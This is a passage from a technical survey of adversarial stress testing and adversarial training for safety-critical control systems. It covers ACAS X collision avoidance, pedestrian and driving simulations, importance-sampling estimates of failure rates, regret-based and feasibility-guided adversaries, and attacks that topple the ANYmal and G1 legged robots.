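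$R_E$ is a nonnegative bonus, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the episode came to a failure. The adversary maximizes the sum of its rewards, and adding the logarithms of the disturbance probabilities gives the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. Among the sequences that end in failure, the most likely one therefore has the highest total reward. The miss distance lets the adversary improve before it has caused any failure.

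The parts of the reward have to be in proportion. In the example, the log-probability terms lower the adversary's reward by 2 for the even sequence and by 8 for the four hard pushes, ignoring a constant that is the same for both. If the bonus is zero and the penalty is 1 for every $\sigma$ by which the pushes fall short, leaving the robot alone lowers the reward by 8, so the adversary learns the even sequence. If the penalty is only 0.1 per $\sigma$, leaving the robot alone lowers the reward by 0.8, and the adversary learns to do almost nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough gap between the bonus and the penalty.

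### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems instruct pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

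Only the pilots' choices of how to fly were random, and these followed a statistical model built from radar data on US airspace. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, following a first instruction after five seconds and a later one after three.

ACAS X came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the adversary could not set that state directly. Instead, it chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the adversary could return to a promising point by replaying them. It used Monte Carlo tree search to look for good sequences of seeds.

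The simplest tests searched 100 starting positions each. Another version, differential stress testing, runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with each collision avoidance system. The reward has the same three parts, but the bonus and the miss distance have the opposite sign for the second system, so the adversary looks for flights in which only the first system fails.

| Search | Starting positions | Near collisions found |
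|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, ACAS X | 100 | 18 |
| Three aircraft, ACAS X | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 starting positions |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 starting positions |

The adversary's 18% success rate in the two-aircraft search gives little information about the system's failure rate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated about six million encounters and estimated 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 for a later version of ACAS X, compared with 2.2 for TCAS. Random simulation with the same computing time as the adversary found no near collisions.

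The search found 39% more near collisions for TCAS than for ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues call reassuring since other studies also found ACAS X safer. This count is weak evidence that ACAS X is safer because the search kept the ten best flights from each starting position, so several near collisions can be variants of one encounter.

The descriptions of the failures are more useful than the counts. In one three-aircraft encounter, all three aircraft received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. Each pair of aircraft coordinates separately, and in rare cases the messages conflict for all three at once. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and the teams behind ACAS X and TCAS were working on it. The differential search also showed a drawback of ACAS X's late alerts, which are meant to avoid unnecessary alarms. In some encounters with fast climbs or descents,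 TCAS alerted earlier and prevented a near collision that ACAS X did not.

Lee and colleagues report a density for each flight, such as $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$ for the three-aircraft coordination failure and $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for a two-aircraft case. These densities are not probabilities. Their values depend on whether turns are measured in degrees or radians, and each is a product whose number of factors depends on the length of the flight. They also leave out how unusual the starting position was. In one of the differential cases, Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

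### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the amount of noise in the car's sensor readings of their positions and speeds. The car braked for the closest pedestrian in the road and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into it.

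In one scenario, a single pedestrian started 4 metres from the middle of the lane, and the adversary hardly had to do anything. The pedestrian kept walking at a normal pace, and the car hit them because it reacted only once they were in the road. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car watch the area beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, which had a pedestrian starting closer to the lane, the adversary made a pedestrian turn towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian. The adversary they trained with deep reinforcement learning received a total reward of −1.7 in the first scenario and −62 and −52 in the others, which reflects this difference.

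However, Koren and colleagues did not use the log-probability in their reward. They replaced it with $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its average in units of its usual spread. For a single push in the earlier example, $M$ is the size of the push divided by $\sigma$. This substitute reverses the order of the attacks:

| Pushes | Log-probability, without the constant | Substitute reward |
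|---|---|---|
| Sixteen of $0.5\sigma$ | −2 | −6.5 |
| Four of $2\sigma$ | −8 | −4.4 |
| One of $8\sigma$ | −32 | −2.2 |

The substitute grows so slowly with $M$ that it penalizes one very large push less than many small ones. The collisions in the two scenarios with a swerving pedestrian may therefore not be the most likely ones, even under the paper's own model. The scenario where the pedestrian keeps walking does not have this problem, because the collision required almost no deviation.

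Koren and colleagues also reported that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needed. But in their scenario with the pedestrian 4 metres away, deep reinforcement learning took 800,000 steps and tree search took 1.85 million, so the share was about 43%. The tree search figure is also its average count multiplied by 100, to represent the runs needed for confidence in its result. A single run of tree search found a collision in that scenario after about 18,500 steps on average.

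The method also works on systems that do not act step by step. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that turns a flight plan into a path for the autopilot. The adversary chose waypoints and winds, and the software ran only once the plan was complete. The reward combined the log-probability with the miss distance even when a failure occurred, so that the search would favour severe failures as well as likely ones. The search found more failures than random sampling did, and the failures it found were more likely.

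### The likeliest path and the failure rate

In the example with sixteen pushes, the sum of the pushes has a standard deviation of $4\sigma$, so a fall requires a sum at least two standard deviations above average, which has a probability of 2.3%. Neither the adversary's four pushes nor the most likely sequence gives this probability, because each is a single sequence and the probability of a fall is the total over all sequences that end in a fall.

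Ranking failures by their most likely path can even place a rarer failure above a more common one. Suppose a software fault also makes the robot fall whenever the first push lies between $1.50\sigma$ and $1.51\sigma$. The most likely way to trigger it is a first push of $1.5\sigma$ followed by none, which has an exponent of −1.125. This is 2.4 times as likely as sixteen pushes of $0.5\sigma$, so adaptive stress testing would report the software fault. But the first push lands in that range only 0.13% of the time, so the fault causes about one eighteenth as many falls as the accumulated pushes. A simulator quirk can also be triggered by only a narrow range of disturbances.

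### Weighting the runs

Estimating the failure rate by random simulation is slow, because 98 in 100 runs of the example end without a fall. Importance sampling makes falls more common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The tester adds $0.5\sigma$ to the average of every push, so that the sum is now $8\sigma$ on average and half of the runs fail. Each failing run then counts not as one failure but as a fraction of one, equal to how likely its pushes were under the original distribution divided by how likely they were under the shifted one. For a run whose pushes add up to $S$, this weight is

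$$W = \exp\left(2 - \frac{0.5\,S}{\sigma}\right)$$

A run that only just fails, with $S = 8\sigma$, has a weight of 0.135, and one with $S = 12\sigma$ has a weight of 0.018. Adding the weights of the failing runs and dividing by the number of all runs gives a failure rate of 2.3% on average, the same rate as in random simulation. This method needs about 230 runs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the estimate, compared with about 4,300 for random simulation.

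The gain depends on which pushes the tester makes more likely. Suppose the tester follows the impatient adversary instead, and adds $2\sigma$ to the average of the first four pushes only. Half of the runs still fail, and the weighted average is still correct in the long run, but the same precision now takes about 54 million runs. Most of the failing runs have tiny weights because they resemble the adversary's improbable attack. The failures that account for most of the 2.3% appear very rarely, and each has a large weight. A sample of ordinary size would usually miss them and give an estimate that is far too low. An adversary that finds implausible failures can therefore make the estimate worse than using no adversary.

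### Learned adversaries that estimate a rate

Uesato and colleagues also chose the sampling distribution with the network that predicted which starting poses make their humanoid fall. The program draws a pose $x$ from the usual distribution and runs the humanoid from it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of a fall. Otherwise it draws another pose. It weights each observed fall by $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ and rescales the total.

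The square root appears because each run is random, so the humanoid may stay up even from a bad pose. The standard deviation of a rare yes-or-no outcome is roughly proportional to the square root of its probability. A pose that is 100 times as likely as another to lead to a fall should therefore get 10 times as many runs, relative to how often it normally occurs.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts. On the humanoid, random testing needed 510,000 episodes and their method needed 15,000. On a simulated racing car, where the adversary chose the shape of the track, random testing needed 11,000 and their method needed 750. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than the 3,100-fold and 198-fold reductions for finding a first failure, because estimating the rate requires samples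 from every kind of failure.

If the network wrongly marks a pose as safe, the method seldom tries it, and the estimate will usually come out too low. Uesato and colleagues argue that this may be less of a problem in their case because the network learned from weaker policies and so tends to overestimate the danger. On the humanoid, it also assigns a higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. They suggest running random tests alongside the method and relying on those if they find at least several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

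Their adversary acted only before an episode began, but Feng, Sun and colleagues trained one that acts throughout a drive in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The surrounding cars behave like human drivers in naturalistic driving data collected at the University of Michigan. When a crash is possible, a network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a specific hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The car's other manoeuvres keep their natural proportions to one another, so every crash that could happen in natural traffic remains possible.

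Their first experiment shows why an ordinary reward for crashes would not do. With a reward of 20 for every crash, three cars learned to surround the test vehicle together until it hit one of them. To estimate a rate, Feng and colleagues instead used

$$r = -\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}} \; W_{\pi} \; W_{b}$$

The first factor is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. $W_\pi$ is the run's importance weight under the traffic the network is learning to create, and $W_b$ is its weight under the traffic that generated the training data. A crash that is fairly common in natural traffic but rare in the test traffic has a large weight and gets a large penalty, so the network learns to produce that kind of crash more often.

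Under this reward, a run without a crash earns zero, the highest possible score. A network that learns from traffic it generates itself can therefore improve its score by avoiding the crashes that are hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided the problem by generating all the training data with a fixed rule, under which the dangerous car makes its hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

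On a two-lane highway, the test vehicle crashed in 0.32% of the 400-metre runs in hostile traffic and 0.000016% of those in natural traffic, or about one crash in 2.5 million kilometres. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. Estimating the crash rate with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic and 91,000 in hostile traffic. The hostile traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model that it had not trained against, about a thousand times faster than natural traffic. The 234 million natural runs used to check the estimates contained only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal an error of 10% or 20%, and the comparison for each type of crash rests on even fewer.

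Feng and colleagues also tested a real car among virtual cars on two physical tracks in Michigan. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million. To make the tests feasible for an academic group, they replaced the driver models fitted to the data with simplified ones. The results show that the method works with a physical vehicle, but the crash rates are for a car among simplified drivers.

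### Sampling the whole range of failures

The failures in the pushing example do not look like the most likely sequence. In a typical fall, the pushes average about $0.6\sigma$ but vary by about $\sigma$ around that average, so roughly four of the sixteen go the wrong way. Several recent methods try to generate such typical failures. Their target is the disturbance model restricted to the runs that fail:

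$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{failure}}(x)}{P(\text{failure})}$$

This distribution usually can't be written down, because the only way to find out which runs fail is to run the simulator. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model to sample from it. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples in many small steps. Here, the examples are sequences of sensor errors that make a simulated car collide with another at a four-way intersection, and the errors follow a normal distribution.

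*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) evaluates its generated failures with three measures. The first is the share of generated runs that end in a collision. Density measures how well the generated failures match the most common kinds of failure, and coverage measures how much of the full variety they include. The paper then uses the generated failures to train a planner to avoid them.

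Poor coverage can make an estimate badly wrong without any warning sign. Suppose the robot also falls backward if the pushes add up to $-8\sigma$ or less, which doubles the true failure rate to 4.6%. A tester who adds $0.5\sigma$ to every push will see a backward fall in about 3 of 100,000 runs. With 1,000 runs, the estimate will almost always miss these falls and be about 2.3%, with a small standard error. If one backward fall does occur, its weight of at least 400 raises the estimate above 40%.

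*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of runs. It also discusses classical results that apply to weighted averages as well, such as Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average when every term lies in a known range. With forward falls only, no weighted result in the example exceeds 0.135, so the inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.6 percentage points with 95% confidence after 1,000 runs. Once backward falls are possible, the weights have no upper limit and the inequality no longer gives a bound. A tester can restore a bound by leaving a share of the runs unshifted, so that no kind of failure becomes much rarer in the test than it is under the model.

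Testers now use these methods on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based sampler to a driving system that includes safety overrides and separate modes for arrival, highway driving and departure. Both methods add sensor errors without modifying the planning software. A run without a collision receives a penalty based on the smallest distance to another vehicle during the drive. Both methods also assume a given probability for each error sequence, which adaptive stress testing includes in its reward and the diffusion-based sampler uses as its starting distribution.

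### When the disturbance model is wrong

Every method for estimating how likely a failure is relies on the disturbance model $p(x)$. Importance sampling corrects for drawing disturbances from the adversary's distribution instead of $p(x)$, but not for errors in $p(x)$, because the weights are calculated from it. If $p(x)$ is wrong, more runs bring the estimate closer to the wrong number, and the confidence interval shrinks around it.

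A small error in the disturbance model distorts the estimated probability of a failure more when the failure is rarer. Suppose the real pushes have a standard deviation 20% larger than the model assumes. The chance that they add up to at least $8\sigma$ is then 4.8% instead of 2.3%. If the robot falls only when they reach $20\sigma$, the model gives a chance of 1 in 3.5 million, but the true chance is about 1 in 65,000, more than 50 times as high.

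The model can also give the right probability for each push but the wrong one for their sum. Adaptive stress testing, as Lee and colleagues define it, assumes that disturbances are independent over time. Real gusts cluster in time, and a wrongly modelled mass pulls the robot in a consistent direction, as Morimoto and Doya pointed out. If every pair of pushes has a correlation of only 0.1, the chance of a fall rises from 2.3% to 10%, even though records of individual pushes would still match the model.

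In the aircraft study, the disturbance model overestimated the probability of some near collisions and excluded others. In some of the near collisions found, a pilot suddenly accelerated vertically towards another aircraft as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such cases are even rarer than their model predicts, because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives any instruction, and the simulator left out those warnings. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions eventually, so no search could find the near collisions that would happen if a pilot ignored an instruction altogether.

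Driving models have similar gaps. Feng and colleagues had to replace the default drivers in the traffic simulator they used, which never crash, before they could estimate a meaningful crash rate. Their fitted drivers account for traffic and the shape of the road but not for the weather. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, whatever the car does, though they acknowledge that real pedestrians may respond to the car.

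Testers can check the tails of a disturbance model only by observing rare events, which takes the lengthy testing that these methods are meant to avoid. Some failures depend less on the tails than others. In a fall caused by sixteen pushes of about $0.5\sigma$, every push is ordinary, since almost a third of all pushes are at least that strong in the same direction. A few hours of measurements could confirm how often such pushes occur and whether they come in runs. A fall that needs a single push of $8\sigma$ depends on a part of the distribution that nobody has observed, so its estimated probability depends mostly on the formula chosen for the tail.

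## Whether a failure could have been avoided and whether it occurs on physical systems

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when another car pulls into its lane at 10 m/s. If the first car can brake at 8 m/s² and has no room to steer around, it needs a gap of at least 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m to avoid a collision. A crash after a cut-in 5 m ahead is therefore unavoidable and gives no information about the policy under test. If the policy brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 12.5 m, so it crashes after cut-ins between 6.25 and 12.5 m ahead that a better policy would survive. An adversary rewarded for crashes has no reason to choose these cut-ins over closer ones, which are the most certain to cause a crash.

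Designers can exclude unavoidable failures by changing the adversary's reward or by keeping it away from situations where no policy could succeed. An avoidable failure may still occur only in the simulator, and the best way to find out is to test whether it also occurs on a physical machine.

### Rewarding regret

Regret is the gap between the return a policy achieves in a scenario and the best return any policy could achieve there. Suppose a policy scores 0 in scenario A, where the best achievable score is also 0, and 40 in scenario B, where the best is 90. Its regret is 0 in A and 50 in B. An adversary that minimizes the policy's score picks A, where training cannot improve the policy, while one that maximizes regret picks B, where training could raise the score by up to 50 points.

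The best achievable score is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second learner that attempts the same task, which they call the antagonist. In their method, PAIRED, the adversary chooses the settings $\theta$ of an environment, such as the positions of walls in a maze. The protagonist $\pi^P$ and the antagonist $\pi^A$ then each play in that environment, and the regret is

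$$\text{Regret}_\theta = U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P)$$

where $U_\theta$ is the return in environment $\theta$. The adversary and the antagonist both learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. A maze without a route to the goal earns the adversary nothing, because the antagonist fails there too.

Regret also favours easy scenarios that the protagonist still fails. If the antagonist scores 90 in a short maze and 60 in a long one, and the protagonist fails in both, the short maze has the higher regret. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones. The difficulty therefore rises with the protagonist's skill, without the schedules that other methods use to limit the adversary.

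The estimate is accurate only if the antagonist performs well. If the antagonist scores 45 in scenario B, the estimated regret is 5 instead of 50, and the adversary gains little by returning there. A weakness that both learners share produces no estimated regret. Even learners trained separately can share a weakness, as the ring attack in Go worked against programs from different groups.

The regret estimate can also be too high. Each agent plays several times in an environment, and Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. This is reasonable in a maze, where one success proves that a route exists. But suppose luck decides whether a robot crosses a moving platform, and both agents succeed half the time. If each makes four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the estimated regret averages 0.94 − 0.5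 = 0.44, although the agents are equally good.

If every policy scores 0 in a particular scenario, every policy has the same worst result, and the minimax criterion cannot separate a policy that solves everything solvable from one that solves nothing. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing the worst regret avoids this problem under two conditions. Scores must fall into two classes, success and failure, with a gap between the classes that is larger than the spread within either, and some policy must succeed wherever success is possible. The regret criterion then picks such a policy. They also show that PAIRED's protagonist has this minimax-regret policy if all three learners reach equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist have together found their best response, but they note that joint training may not converge.

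In maze experiments, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials in a hand-designed labyrinth they had never seen. Agents trained against a minimax adversary reached it in 10% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomization in none. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and both other groups in 0%.

They also tested the hopper with an adversary that added torque to each joint. They raised its strength from 10% to 100% of the protagonist's over 300 training iterations and then left it unrestrained. The minimax adversary drove the protagonist's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable, and its protagonist coped better with changed mass and friction. But few designers would give a minimax adversary that much strength, and Vinitsky's group had limited theirs to a quarter of the protagonist's range. The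 experiment therefore shows that PAIRED's regret objective needs less tuning of the adversary's strength, but not whether it beats a minimax adversary whose strength is well tuned.

### Keeping the adversary to scenarios that a driver can survive

A designer can also work out which situations are survivable and train the adversary to stay within them. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, do this for simulated driving. They use a function $h(s)$ that is positive when the tested car is too close to another vehicle in state $s$, and negative otherwise. The quantity that matters is

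$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t)$$

$V^*(s)$ measures the worst moment of a drive starting from state $s$, under the policy that makes that moment as mild as possible. If $V^*(s)$ is zero or less, some policy can stay safe from $s$ onwards. The set of all such states is the largest feasible region. In the braking example, it contains every gap of at least 6.25 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and at least 25 m at 20 m/s.

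Chen and colleagues train a network to estimate $V^*$ from recorded drives by several driving programs, because data from one fixed program would show only what that program can avoid. The adversary controls nearby cars. It learns from its usual reward while the tested car is inside the feasible region and stays there at the next step. Otherwise it learns to get the tested car out of danger.

The table shows results for one driving program at junctions in two simulated towns. The infeasible ratio measures how much the tested car ended up in situations the network judged hopeless.

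| Adversary | Town05: collisions | Town05: infeasible ratio | Town02: collisions | Town02: infeasible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feasibility guidance | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Fixed penalty for hopeless situations | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

In Town05, FREA cut collisions to less than a seventh but reduced the infeasible ratio by only about an eighth. The two measures can diverge because a situation counts as infeasible when no policy could keep the car beyond a set distance from other vehicles, and coming within that distance need not cause a crash. FREA's adversary also backs off once the car is in such a situation. Error in the learned feasible region is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the region changes with the training settings, which they attribute to limited data. If the network classifies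 a feasible cut-in as infeasible, the adversary will avoid a scenario from which the protagonist could have learned.

The guidance also made the test results depend less on which driving program the adversary had trained against. A second program, PlanT, crashed in 61% of Town05 runs when the unguided adversary had trained against the first program, and in 45% when it had trained against PlanT. With FREA, the guided adversary, the crash rates were 10% and 9%.

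A survivable scenario can still be unrealistic. FREA's cars, for example, tend to break traffic rules. *SaFeR* (2026) addresses this by combining a learned estimate of the feasible region with a model of human driving, so that the adversary chooses among manoeuvres that are likely under that model. *ScenePilot* (2026) targets scenarios that are physically solvable but that the tested policy fails, which in the braking example are the cut-ins between 6.25 and 12.5 m. A threshold sets how close to the physical limit the adversary may go, and the method sweeps through several thresholds to avoid repeatedly producing the same extreme manoeuvre. Further training on these scenarios consistently lowered crash rates on the SafeBench driving benchmark.

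### Giving the adversary something to lose

A game stops being zero-sum when the adversary's reward includes anything other than the protagonist's loss. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) gave each adversarial car a personal reward for following its route and arriving quickly. A car that rams the tested car loses this reward, so it has to make the tested car fail while driving sensibly. The tested car followed fixed rules, and it failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table shows how often each car failed in 1,000 simulated episodes with one adversarial car.

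| Other car | Tested car fails | Other car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Pure attacker | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Attacker with a personal reward | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Wachi's full method | 78.1% | 2.8% |

Adding the personal reward alone nearly stopped the attacks. Most of the recovery to 78.1% came from techniques for learning from rare failures. The full method assigns more of the failure reward to moments when the adversarial car was close to the tested one, and stores failed episodes separately so that they make up a fixed share of the training data. In one of the resulting accidents, the tested car hit a rock while the adversarial car touched nothing. Wachi did not check whether a better driver could have missed the rock. The personal reward therefore excludes deliberate ramming but does not guarantee that a failure was avoidable.

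Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a different extra reward in a simpler setting. A simulated car had to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could alter its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values, or 0.6 m/s² and 4°. In a zero-sum game the largest disturbance is almost always the adversary's best choice, which makes the adversary predictable, and the protagonist overfits to it. Ma and colleagues therefore gave the adversary

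$$r_2 = -r_1 + r_c$$

$r_1$ is the protagonist's reward, and $r_c$ adds 3 points per step for each of the two disturbances that stays below its maximum. An adversary with precise control could earn this bonus by keeping its disturbances just under their maximums. This adversary samples its disturbances from a normal distribution, so it has to center them well below their maximums to earn the bonus reliably.

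The bonus changes which behavior earns the adversary the most reward. Under the paper's reward terms, the protagonist can earn at most 3.5 points per step, so an adversary that keeps both disturbances below the maximum gains at least 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 points for every step the car stays on the road. Forcing the car off the road earns the adversary at most 11 points and ends the episode, so it earns more by letting the car drive for five more steps. This adversary learns to interfere steadily with the driving and has little incentive to look for crashes.

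Ma and colleagues trained one policy without an adversary and four with one. Two of the four used RARL and two used a neural-network version of fictitious self-play, with one zero-sum and one non-zero-sum version of each. They ran every policy 500 times in each test and measured driving quality and how often the car left the road. Only non-zero-sum fictitious self-play improved safety across the tests, and it slightly reduced driving quality. It had no crashes against a newly trained adversary, though its true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Most of the other adversarially trained policies were worse in both safety and driving quality than the policy trained without an adversary. Only one network was trained per setup, so some of these differences may be due to luck in training.

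Two of the tests approximated a real vehicle. Ma's group had observed that the test car's steering lagged behind its commands, so in one test they limited steering changes to 4.5° per 0.05-second step. In the other, they varied the distance between the axles. They did not test any of the policies on the physical car and left that to future work.

### Falls on a real walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested learned attacks on ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg. Their main target was a neural controller that had run on such robots in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments, and that rarely failed in the field. Their adversary could do three things:

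- change the commanded walking speed by up to 0.5 m/s and the turning rate by up to 0.5 rad/s,
- add an error of up to 3° to the body orientation that the controller receives,
- push on the feet with up to 15 N.

The 3° limit has a physical basis. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements as it walked on flat indoor ground, and the error peaked at almost 3°. Errors grow on slippery or uneven ground. The researchers also limited how fast the adversary could change its output, to a tenth of the maximum per 0.02-second step.

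An ordinary learned attacker switches abruptly between extreme values, which real sensor errors do not do. Shi and colleagues therefore trained the attacker with an added penalty proportional to the product of the norms of its network's weight layers. This product limits how much the output can change when the input changes. If the network has three layers with norms of 2, 3 and 4, the product is 24, so changing every input by at most 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.24.

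The adversary also needed its own reward. When it received the negative of the controller's walking reward, it made the robot walk badly but did not topple it, because a fallen robot earns zero reward and a badly walking one earns less. Shi and colleagues instead penalized the adversary for every step that the robot stayed up and rewarded it for tilting and shaking the body and overloading the motors. This game is also non-zero-sum, but its reward trains the adversary more directly to cause failure, unlike the driving study's bonus for weak disturbances.

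For the test on the physical robot, the adversary controlled only the commands and the orientation error. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in the laboratory, where a safety stop cut in before it hit the ground. When Shi and colleagues scaled the error down to 2°, it stayed up in both. The robot therefore began to fall somewhere between 2° and 3° in both simulation and reality, which is strong evidence that this failure does not depend on a fault in the simulator. The table lists which failures they tried on hardware.

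| Failure in simulation | What the adversary controlled | On the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on flat ground | commands, orientation error up to 3° | reproduced |
| No fall on flat ground | the same, error up to 2° | no fall either |
| Fall with pushes on the feet | commands, orientation error, foot forces | simulation only |
| Fall at the edge of stairs | attack that uses the terrain | simulation only |
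| Body hits a front leg, or a knee motor exceeds its torque limit | commands, orientation error | simulation only |

The fall occurred on a real robot, but that does not make it likely. Within these limits, none of the three kinds of disturbance could topple the robot alone, but any two together could. A fall therefore needs a sensor error and a matching series of commands, and Shi and colleagues did not estimate how often that happens. They consider the risk not negligible because field failures of well-developed controllers often have several causes.

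Random testing would be unlikely to find such sequences. On a simpler controller in simulation, four standard push tests with the same 100 N limit as the adversary caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot under this controller with joysticks. Three succeeded, with average survival times of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary with similarly limited information and control took 1.4 seconds. Chance disturbances therefore seem unlikely to topple a robot this way on flat ground.

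### Retraining, and what contact physics may hide

Shi and colleagues then continued training the main controller in simulation, using the learned adversary in 5% of cases and the usual random disturbances in the rest. New adversaries, with orientation errors of up to 5°, could not topple the robot under the retrained controller, either in simulation or on hardware, even while a person also pushed it. The retraining barely changed how accurately the robot followed its commands. The failure under the original attack, at 3°, was therefore avoidable.

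Retraining does not always protect against new attacks. In one experiment, the simpler controller was trained only against pushes from one side, and a new adversary that could push from both sides toppled it by pushing from the other. Gleave's retrained runner had also lost to new adversaries.

Pushes on the feet and falls at stair edges depend heavily on how the simulator calculates contact between a foot and the ground. Simulators simplify this calculation, so an adversary might learn to produce a slip or bounce that would not happen on a real floor. Shi and colleagues checked for simulator errors by repeating the attack on the robot and comparing the joint movements, but only for the attack through commands and orientation errors on flat ground. They could not reproduce the forces accurately, and they avoided uneven terrain for safety. The failures most likely to depend on errors in the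 contact model were therefore not tested on hardware.

There is indirect evidence that what the controller learned about contact carried over to the physical robot. The adversary in retraining used all three kinds of disturbance, including foot forces. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered. The retrained controller also walked on sand, slippery ditches and steep mountain paths. These demonstrations have no trial counts and do not separate the effect of the foot forces from that of the other disturbances.

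The same attack method also worked in simulation on a controller for the Unitree A1, a different four-legged robot. That controller plans its steps with a model of the robot's physics and contains no neural network. Weaknesses of this kind are therefore not limited to learned controllers, although the method produced a new attack for the A1, which may not exploit the same flaw.

### Physical robots trained against adversaries

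The original ANYmal controller had been trained with domain randomization, so the comparison on the whiteboard and the mattress is a rare hardware test of domain randomization with and without an adversary. In simulation, Shi and colleagues made a more controlled comparison between a controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 N and one trained without pushes. The controller trained with pushes withstood stronger attacks, but a learned adversary within the same 100 N limit still toppled it. Training it against the adversary further increased the force needed to topple it, most clearly on uneven ground.

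*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains controllers for the Unitree G1 humanoid against an adversary that alters both the observations and the motor commands. The adversary also chooses at each step whether to attack, and each attack subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from its reward. If $\lambda = 2$, and a disturbance would gain the adversary 0.5 points while the robot stands firmly on both feet and 5 points as a foot lands, it attacks only at landings. Zhang and colleagues argue that constant attacks waste effort on stable postures and teach the robot to always move defensively.

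The adversary maximizes its own value, which rises when the robot fails, minus the value of the robot's policy. Zhang and colleagues chose this non-zero-sum form because they think an adversary in a zero-sum game may stop improving, after which the robot's policy overfits to a weak opponent. The adversary and the robot's policy train in turns, starting from a controller that can already walk.

Zhang and colleagues report that the physical G1 crossed challenging terrain and followed fast whole-body movements for long periods, and they attribute a significant gain in the real robot's robustness to the adversary. They argue that domain randomization cannot pinpoint a network's weaknesses and that too much of it degrades performance. They describe earlier work in which a four-legged robot learned to resist a disturbance attacker in a zero-sum game, and a humanoid method that trains the upper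 and lower body as adversaries.

*ADAPT* (2026) prepares a robot for unexpected forces without a learned adversary. It trains the same humanoid model to walk for 15,000 iterations, then for another 20,000 with external forces and torques on its torso and hands. The controller also receives an estimate of the disturbance acting on it, and it runs on a physical G1. A controller that can sense a steady load may not need to prepare for every load at once, as a minimax policy does. Testing whether an adversary adds anything to such training would require counting how often this controller and an adversarially trained one fall on the same robot, after the same amount of simulated experience.

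## Training a safety critic on failures the adversary finds

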